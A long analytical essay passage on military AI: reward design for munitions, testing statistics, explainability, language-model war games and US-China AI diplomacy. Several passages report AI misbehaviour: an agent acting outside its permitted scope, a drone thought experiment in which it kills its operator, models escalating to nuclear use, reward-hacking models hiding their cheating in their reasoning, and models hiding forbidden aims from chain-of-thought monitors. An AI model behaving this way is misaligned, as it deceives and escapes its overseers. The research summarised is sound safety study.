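The equivalent for a weapon is a bad choice of what each outcome is worth. Suppose engineers train the munition in a simulator, giving it 1 point for hitting a tank and taking away c points for hitting anything else. If the chance that the object is a tank is q, diving is worth q − (1 − q) × c points on average, so the program learns to dive whenever q is greater than c / (1 + c). If the engineers leave the penalty out, c is zero and the program dives at anything. With a penalty of 1, it dives when a tank is more likely than not, and engineers who want it to be 90 per cent sure must set the penalty at 9. To choose the penalty, they must decide how many missed tanks are as bad as one wrecked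 harvester.

The best-known military example was hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for refusing it permission to strike. He later said he had misspoken and meant a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run such a simulation. Real cases have occurred outside weapons programmes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their permitted scope during tests.

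### Machines that react to other machines

Two systems that each behave sensibly alone can behave badly together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. The price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

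The same arithmetic applies to two militaries that respond to each other. If one answers each move with *a* times as much force and the other with *b* times as much, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and dies away when it is less. Setting *a* just below 1 (0.9983, say) does not prevent a spiral if *b* is large enough to push the product above 1. Neither Washington nor Beijing can work out that product from its own tests.

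A faster case occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent during the day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010), a fund's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most of these programs probably followed written rules, so such a spiral can occur without machine learning. The pause worked because all the traders used one exchange with the power to impose it, a power nobody has over two navies.

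Learned systems can develop strategies that nobody programmed. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek many millions of times. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. Eventually the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor to a shelter, a move the designers had not known their simulator allowed.

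Anyone testing a swarm has to look for such surprises in many possible interactions. If 80 aircraft respond to one another, there are 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, as well as larger groups. Public evidence about failures in learned military swarms is thin, so the argument relies on markets and games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) is closer to the military case, but it describes a single war game. In that game, set in East Asia, human players had autonomous forces, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended.

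### What testing can prove

If a weapon fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need that chance to be 5 per cent or lower at p = 1/10,000:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

So they need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If failures occur, the claim takes longer to support.

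| Failures seen | Trials needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 77,500 |

A classifier can process 30,000 pictures in minutes, but the pictures may not be independent trials. If they consist of 100 frames from each of 300 flights, the frames from one flight share the same weather, ground and vehicles. The evidence may then be worth little more than 300 trials, which support a claimed error rate of about 1 in 100.

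The trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Ten conditions with five settings each produce 9,765,625 combinations, and 30,000 trials could cover only 0.3 per cent of them.

Engineers can partly address this by testing every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Ten conditions with five settings each make 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, so there are 1,125 to cover. Each trial covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. This method finds any failure that one or two conditions reliably cause. It might have exposed the flaw in the Air Force recogniser, which failed when the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, but only if the testers had included viewing angle among the conditions.

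A failure rate is also an average over the conditions that testers happened to use, and an enemy can choose different ones. Suppose a munition fails once in 10,000 uses in clear air and once in 5 in a certain kind of smoke. If that smoke appears in one trial in 10,000, the measured failure rate is only about 1.2 in 10,000. An enemy who discovers the weakness will use the smoke every day, raising the rate to 1 in 5. Past averages are a fair guide to a jet engine's reliability because nobody chooses the weather to make the engine fail.

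Retraining on fresh pictures changes many of the weights at once, and the new version may fail where the old one succeeded, so the 30,000 earlier passes no longer prove anything about it. Testers can easily test a new classifier on their stored pictures, but they cannot do this with an autonomous vehicle, because a new version steers differently and its camera would have recorded something else. An army that retrains every month would need about 1,000 fresh trials a day to support the same claim about each new version.

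### Language models in war games

There is often no correct answer to score decision aids against, so researchers have instead put language models in charge of imaginary countries and watched what they do.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They tested five models, all now long out of date: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at some point, often in sudden jumps that were hard to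 predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attack.

That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in teams, with simulated teams of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made fairly similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive and responded differently to changes in the scenario.

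In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B (from China's Alibaba), Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models were among the more escalatory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more restrained. The models also tended to recommend less escalatory action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A headquarters that replaced one model with another could therefore get different advice about the same crisis, even though no one had decided to change policy.

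For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

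The result most relevant to predictability is that a deadline changed how GPT-5.2 played. It was restrained in open-ended games and usually lost them, but when a game had a known final turn, it escalated much further and won most of the time. Testers who had run only open-ended games would have concluded that it was cautious.

Payne's games were not a random sample of crises, so 20 out of 21 is not an estimate of the probability of nuclear war. He put nuclear powers into acute confrontations and gave them a series of escalating nuclear options. No real city was at risk, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers and strategy textbooks may be imitating them. Real leaders have faced several nuclear crises since 1945 without firing a nuclear weapon. Newer models have also replaced all three that Payne tested, and neither government proposes to let a model decide on nuclear use. Payne thinks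 such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

The objections are strong reasons not to read the games as forecasts, but they are weaker evidence that a decision aid is safe. A staff officer who asks a model for options is also giving it a written scenario, perhaps with a deadline, and small differences in wording may affect the answer in ways he cannot see. Chinese headquarters would have the same problem. War on the Rocks (2026) reports research that found that several models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

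### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes a real case involving a decision aid. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

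The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of the mistake. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board the ship when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

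The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers tend to doubt a strange answer in a chat window, but when the same claim appears in the standard format of an intelligence report, it looks as if a person has already checked it.

This account rests on CNN's reporting, which relied on four unnamed people. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of them described the boarding party and others confirmed the aircraft. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The ship's name and the exact date are not public. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii did not respond to CNN, and The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond either.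 Other outlets repeated CNN's story without adding sources.

The account is specific enough to take seriously, and the Pentagon's silence neither confirms nor refutes it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is weaker, because it is one source's opinion and a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic protest. War on the Rocks nevertheless repeated the claim as fact in an article about what the two governments should discuss.

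The case can support either view of how dangerous such tools are. People checked the report and stopped the operation, as the rules on human judgement are meant to ensure, but they did so very late. One of CNN's sources also said that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and outsiders cannot know how many went unnoticed.

### Dependable machines and unpredictable people

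Engineers can sometimes prove what a learned system will do if its network has few inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 small networks for an experimental system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and recommended a turn. The researchers' program could prove that a network would not give certain kinds of bad advice for any input within a stated range, which no number of trials could do. It also found inputs for which one network broke a rule it was meant to follow, so engineers could correct the fault before anyone flew with it.

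That success depended on having few inputs and rules that people could write down exactly. Five numbers can describe two aircraft well enough, but a camera image contains hundreds of thousands, and nobody can write an exact rule for which images show a tank. Engineers can still make an image classifier more dependable by restricting where and when it is used. A munition that hunts warships in a small area of open water for ten minutes will encounter far fewer unexpected situations than one that hunts tanks in farmland.

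People are also a poor standard of predictability. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning from Yemen after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles, according to Task & Purpose. It destroyed one, whose aviators ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a military lawyer with the carrier group was the first to notice that the supposed missile was showing as friendly. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (The Washington Times, 2025). The mistake closely resembled the Patriot losses of 2003, except that this time the captain had decided to fire.

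Lawfare lists other American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. People also use machines in ways their designers did not plan for. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test in which a fighter pilot switched off his AI assistant before it could help him.

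A fair test compares the machine's error rate with that of a crew doing the same job, and the machine's may be lower. The comparison should also include how the errors are spread over time. Suppose that 1,000 crews each make a mistake on 1 per cent of days, for unrelated reasons. An army can expect about ten mistakes a day and plan for them. If 1,000 munitions run the same network, and it fails in a kind of light that occurs on 1 per cent of days, the average is the same, but the army sees no errors for months and then up to 1,000 in a day. During a crisis with China, the second pattern would be more dangerous. An advantage of identical copies is that a single correction repairs them all.

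An experiment could help settle whether engineering can remove the surprises. Before a trial, the makers would state the failure rate they expected in a place where the weapon had never operated. An independent team would choose the place, the weather and the enemy's tricks. If the makers predicted one failure in 100 and the team saw 15 in 300 independent trials, the prediction would be wrong, since chance would produce that result less than once in a million attempts. Makers who predicted correctly in one new setting after another, and whose systems reported lower confidence whenever their accuracy fell, could make a good case that they had the problem under control. Human crews would need to face the same trials, so that the weapon was compared with actual human performance rather than assumed perfection.

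Combat records would also help if they separated the machine's output from the person's decision. The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows why. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the strike killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and that American commanders relied on an AI-powered program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in that campaign. Lawfare describes speculation that a language model contributed to the strike. To find out, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what data it used, and whether anyone checked.

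## Whether explanations make a weapon safer to use

Investigators who learned what the software had recommended before the strike on Minab would next want to know why it had made that recommendation. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to supply such reasons, and people disagree about how useful they are in a weapon.

Some argue that a commander cannot be held responsible for a decision nobody can explain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington holds that a person who doesn't know the reason for a recommended strike cannot meaningfully authorise it. Conroy reads the laws of war as requiring commanders to know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for using it. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* goes further, proposing a legal requirement that would ban some kinds of weapon outright. Lawyers are still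 asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating, as a lawful attack must be, if nobody can explain its outcome. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), written after a US Cyber Command legal conference, opens with that question.

The opposing position is that measured performance, tight limits on use and a working off switch matter more than explanations. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that soldiers do not need to know why a weapon picks its targets if they know when it will fail and act on that knowledge. He compares advanced systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to predict what they will do without being able to explain why. He argues that explanations mainly help designers and the engineers who trace faults, and that they could do harm in the field because soldiers may assume that a system that gives reasons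 makes fewer mistakes.

Wood's argument is strongest for his own examples, anti-radiation missiles and close-in guns. These follow written criteria, so crews can learn when they go wrong. Crews would find this much harder to learn about a classifier like the Air Force's missile recogniser, which reported high confidence even when it was wrong. The case for explanations also has a weakness, since a false explanation may be worse than none if it makes a bad target look convincing.

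### How to tell whether an explanation is true

Engineers call how closely an explanation matches what the model does its fidelity. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out that an explanation can be faithful for one case but not for the model as a whole. An officer who sees an accurate explanation of one strike therefore learns little about how the model will behave in the next one.

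The safest approach is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. The model is then its own explanation, and anyone can check it by working through the rules by hand. Such models do poorly on raw pictures. Engineers can compromise by having networks detect tracks, a turret and a gun, and letting a written rule combine the three. People can then read that rule, but they can't read how a network decides that something is a gun.

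A pixel map colours the parts of a picture that most affected the network's score. One way to make one is to cover patches of the picture and run the network again. If covering the tracks lowers the score for "tank" from 0.92 to 0.40, and covering the sky changes nothing, the network probably relied on the tracks.

Some saliency maps reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones. Maps that reflected what the networks had learned should then have changed completely, but those from some popular methods barely changed and mostly traced edges in the picture. Even a faithful map shows where the network responded, but not what it took the object for. For example, a map that highlights the long pipe a combine harvester uses to unload grain doesn't reveal whether the network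 mistook the pipe for a gun.

Maps can still expose a bad model. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Ten of 27 students trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing maps that highlighted the snow. The students had time to think and several pictures to compare, as a weapon's testers would.

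Example-based methods find the training pictures most similar to the new one by comparing the numbers the network computes for each picture. An operator might see pictures of three tanks from an exercise next to the new picture. To check whether those tank pictures drove the result, engineers have to remove them from the training data, retrain the network and see whether the score changes, which takes far too long in the field. The method is more useful when it finds nothing similar, because that is a warning of distribution shift.

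Researchers can also look inside a network for patterns of activity that seem to represent an idea, then change a pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence because it tests whether the pattern causes the answer. But the researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they were studying a language model, not a target recogniser.

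Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that nobody could understand even in principle from systems that are too large for anyone to examine in practice, and think almost all models trained on large datasets fall into both groups. Retraining is another obstacle. If engineers retrain a model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before reviewers finish examining the old one.

### Reasons that a language model writes

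A staff officer could read the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, but that text may not describe what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues traced how their model added 36 and 59. One group of internal features approximated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

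In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured how often models' stated reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by cheating. It learned to cheat in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the trick less than 2 per cent of the time.

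A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks too hard to do without writing out steps. The models needed considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people, to hide a forbidden aim from a monitor that read those steps. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers.

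Newer models have replaced those Chen's team tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The findings are also compatible. Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch some bad behaviour, but a list of reasons that leaves out a hint can still mislead the person who relies on it.

Headquarters could use the same test on a decision aid. Suppose a commander choosing between two beaches mentions that he favours the eastern one, and the aid recommends it with five paragraphs about tides and roads. His staff can delete his remark and rerun the request several times, since outputs vary. If the aid now usually recommends the western beach, the commander's remark influenced the original recommendation and the explanation was incomplete.

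### What explanations do to people's decisions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran the largest public effort to find out whether explanations help users. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) describe the programme's aim as helping people "understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA planned the programme in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, teams worked on classification for intelligence analysts and on autonomous systems that learn to carry out simulated missions.

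According to slides published by the National Academies, 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them supervised and 10,800 unsupervised. That total covers many studies with different tasks. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. In work on self-driving cars at Berkeley, letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

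Preference and trust are weak measures for a weapon, since an operator may trust a system that is wrong. Results on performance were more mixed. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them could make users do worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Burnett's group at Oregon State University compared four combinations of pixel maps and explanations of the rewards a system was pursuing. Some had strengths, but none was clearly best (Burnett 2021).

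Experiments outside the programme show that a clear explanation can make a system more predictable to its user but its errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple formula with few features were better at predicting the model's estimates. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

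Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with breathing failure from case notes and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw predictions from models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw pixel maps.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
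|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Sound model, no map | 75.9% |
| Sound model with map | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no map | 61.7% |
| Biased model with map | 63.9% |

When the model was biased, the maps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the body, which should have been a warning. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the bias, and that gain could have been due to chance.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of its answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that a pixel map offers little to an operator who can already see the object clearly, because looking at the picture is quicker than interpreting the map. The reasons for a complicated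 intelligence assessment may offer much more, if they point to sources an analyst can open.

Automation bias occurs without explanations too. In a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people with an automated aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while people with ordinary gauges noticed 97 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were prone to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short course on a new weapon could therefore leave soldiers with just enough knowledge to trust it too much.

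Asking people to decide before they see a machine's answer may help more than explaining the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting a machine's answer, with 199 participants. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. In a weapon system, the operator could be required to label an object before the screen shows the classifier's label.

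Few of these studies involved soldiers or weapons. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and related systems and found repeated warnings that people may trust them too much or too little. More than half of the articles were position papers rather than studies that measured the problem.

### Ten seconds over a field

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asks what level of understanding is appropriate for "any given instance of use". The study separates what people need to understand before, during and after use, according to the summary *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. Before use, people need to understand the system in general. During use, an operator may have seconds to understand one decision. *Explanation in Human-AI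 Systems* (2019) similarly distinguishes learning how a system works, which suits training, from learning why it did something, which suits use.

Suppose the loitering munition has found a possible tank and sends back a picture. The operator has ten seconds before the munition passes the last point at which it can turn away. The picture takes one second to arrive, and her answer takes another to return. She needs three seconds to look at the object and three more to check the map for friendly troops and farms. That leaves two seconds to read an explanation. At four words a second, she can read eight words, while a hundred-word explanation would take 25 seconds.

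Computing an explanation also takes time. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the computation for SHAP, a popular method of dividing credit among a model's inputs, grows exponentially. If engineers divide a picture into 20 patches, an exact answer requires running the network on 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations, which takes over 17 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Engineers can use faster approximations, but someone must then show that they are faithful. Such explanations also start from the machine's suggestion, so the operator works backwards from it instead of looking at the scene herself.

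A single number is quick to read but still hard to use. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) considers a display that gives an 87 per cent probability that an object is a legitimate target. She asks whether that is enough to attack, what the other 13 per cent means, and whether the screen should present the figure as certainty or uncertainty. She also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people took over control, but such information helps only if it is accurate.

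| Explanation | Before launch | During the ten seconds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | Commander checks the limits | Screen shows whether each limit holds | Investigators replay them |
| Pixel maps | Testers look for shortcuts such as snow | At most a glance | Engineers test what misled the network |
| Similar training pictures | Testers find gaps in the data | Warning that nothing similar exists | Engineers find wrong labels |
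| Written reasoning | Staff change the request and compare | Too long to read | A lead to check, not a confession |
| Internal parts | Specialists search for faults | No use | Specialists try to reproduce the error |

If an operator has two seconds to respond, the best message may be "Unlike training pictures: check object". It directs her attention to the picture, though it doesn't explain the score. If she is unsure or doesn't answer, the munition should turn away. It would miss some tanks under this rule, but the rule is easy to read and test.

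If the munition hits a harvester anyway, the ten-second limit no longer matters. Investigators can spend weeks on the pictures, provided the munition transmitted or recorded them along with the exact version of its weights. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and why, for people assessing an AI agent. Participants who followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find a given fault. The result supports Wood's claim that explanations are most valuable to people looking for faults. Such a review also meets part of the opposing demand, since accountability usually involves an inquiry after the event.

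### Safety without a full explanation

The US Air Force relied on tests and a human override when it let software fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA made 21 test flights with programs that had learned air combat in simulators, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It practised defence and then attack before the two jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any moment but never needed to during the dogfights, according to DARPA's announcement in April 2024.

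The programme could proceed without anyone explaining each turn, because each stage risked only a little more than the last. But 21 flights are far too few to rule out rare errors. The X-62A also had an unusually good off switch, because a pilot on board could take the controls. Stopping a munition can depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

A written assurance argument can connect such tests to a decision to field a weapon. In the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, the argument starts with a claim that the system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Developers break this down into smaller claims and attach evidence to each one. For the munition, the claim that it stays inside its search area might rest on code review and flight tests, while the claim that operators catch its errors might rest on exercises with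 deceptive targets. Officials then decide whether to accept the remaining risks. An assurance plan sets out how the argument will stay valid after fielding, so retraining the classifier would require re-examining every claim that depends on its weights.

The method lets critics raise specific objections. If the only decoys in the exercises were wooden tanks, a reviewer can ask how the weapon would respond to harvesters. Pixel maps and studies of a model's internal parts can serve as evidence alongside trial results, so the two positions conflict less in practice than in argument.

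An assurance argument can also be persuasive and wrong. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a written safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the work on it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the document largely as paperwork.

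Limits on use protect people even if both the explanation and the assurance argument are faulty. Puscas sets out three ways to control an autonomous weapon: restricting the weapon itself, for example to certain kinds of target; restricting where and when it operates; and keeping a person able to supervise it. Suppose the classifier's errors give the munition a 1 per cent chance of attacking any harvester it meets, and these errors are independent. In a search area with ten harvesters, the chance of a wrong attack is almost 10 per cent. If the commander shrinks the area until it contains only one harvester, the chance falls to 1 per cent, even though nobody understands the network any better. The munition will also find fewer tanks in the smaller area.

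Somebody still has to know that harvesters are a problem. Testers might have learned this from a pixel map in the laboratory or a trial on a farm in August. An operator who first sees the map with two seconds left can do little with it, and Puscas warns that a supposedly explainable system could shift all the blame for an error onto the operator. It is fairer to hold the commander responsible for sending the munition over farmland at harvest time, and the testers for never testing it on a harvester.

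## What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The United States and China each control only their own weapons, so if shared caution is to restrain both armed forces, the governments have to tell each other something about what they will and won't do. Scholars from the two countries have discussed military AI since 2019, and the governments have had official contacts about AI since 2023. The clearest result so far is a November 2024 statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

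### The scholars' dialogue and the PLA's refusals

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS began a Track II dialogue on AI and security, in which scholars and former officials take part but do not speak for their governments. Its first leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Brookings' then president, a retired Marine general. By 2024 it had produced the two glossaries and an understanding that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight or control.

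It is hard to tell how much of this reached the two governments. Scholars at CISS now comment publicly on the official talks. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, such views help shape the debate in China but do not represent policy. This influence is modest and does not reach the PLA directly.

The Pentagon twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and both times the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda, according to Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS article, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was working there at the time of both requests. A US national commission on AI recommended such talks in March 2021, in particular on how AI affects stability in a crisis.

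The refusals contrasted with public statements by Chinese figures. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, had written in the New York Times in 2020 that the two sides would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI. Fu Ying had also called for talks. Allen concluded that Beijing was improving its reputation by asking for dialogue without any of the burdens of taking part. He also thought China had little incentive to change, because the United States already published a great deal about its own safeguards.

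The account comes from one official on the side that made the requests, and he gives neither the dates of the requests nor the PLA's reasons for refusing. The US government had not acknowledged the refusals when he wrote. But he was well placed to know, and he also identified a structural problem that exists whether or not his account is accurate. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, while China's foreign ministry belongs to the government, so Chinese diplomats cannot speak for the PLA with the authority that American diplomats have when they speak about US forces. An American officer may therefore learn little from a foreign ministry promise about how a Chinese brigade will use a loitering munition.

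### One meeting in Geneva and a sentence in Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve its safety through government talks. They also agreed to restore military contacts, which Beijing had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They did not pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads, though the South China Morning Post had reported days before the meeting that they were ready to do so.

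The talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Neither government named a defence official among its participants.

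The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for another meeting.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these points in their own accounts of the meeting.

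The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, not the information that leads up to that decision. Allen's CSIS article describes a hypothetical Chinese early-warning system that uses AI and wrongly reports an American surprise attack. If Xi then ordered what he believed was retaliation, a human would still have controlled the decision, as the sentence requires. The Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Washington therefore promised nothing new in Lima. The statement was a bigger step for Beijing, which publishes much less about its nuclear command.

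The second point, about military AI in general, is closer to officers' worries about machine-learning weapons. But it is too vague for anyone to breach, because a government could call itself prudent whether it tested a munition ten times or 30,000 times before fielding it.

### From Beijing to the White House in 2026

After Geneva the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to aisafetychina. President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. That aim concerns hackers and terrorists, and has little to do with either military's weapons.

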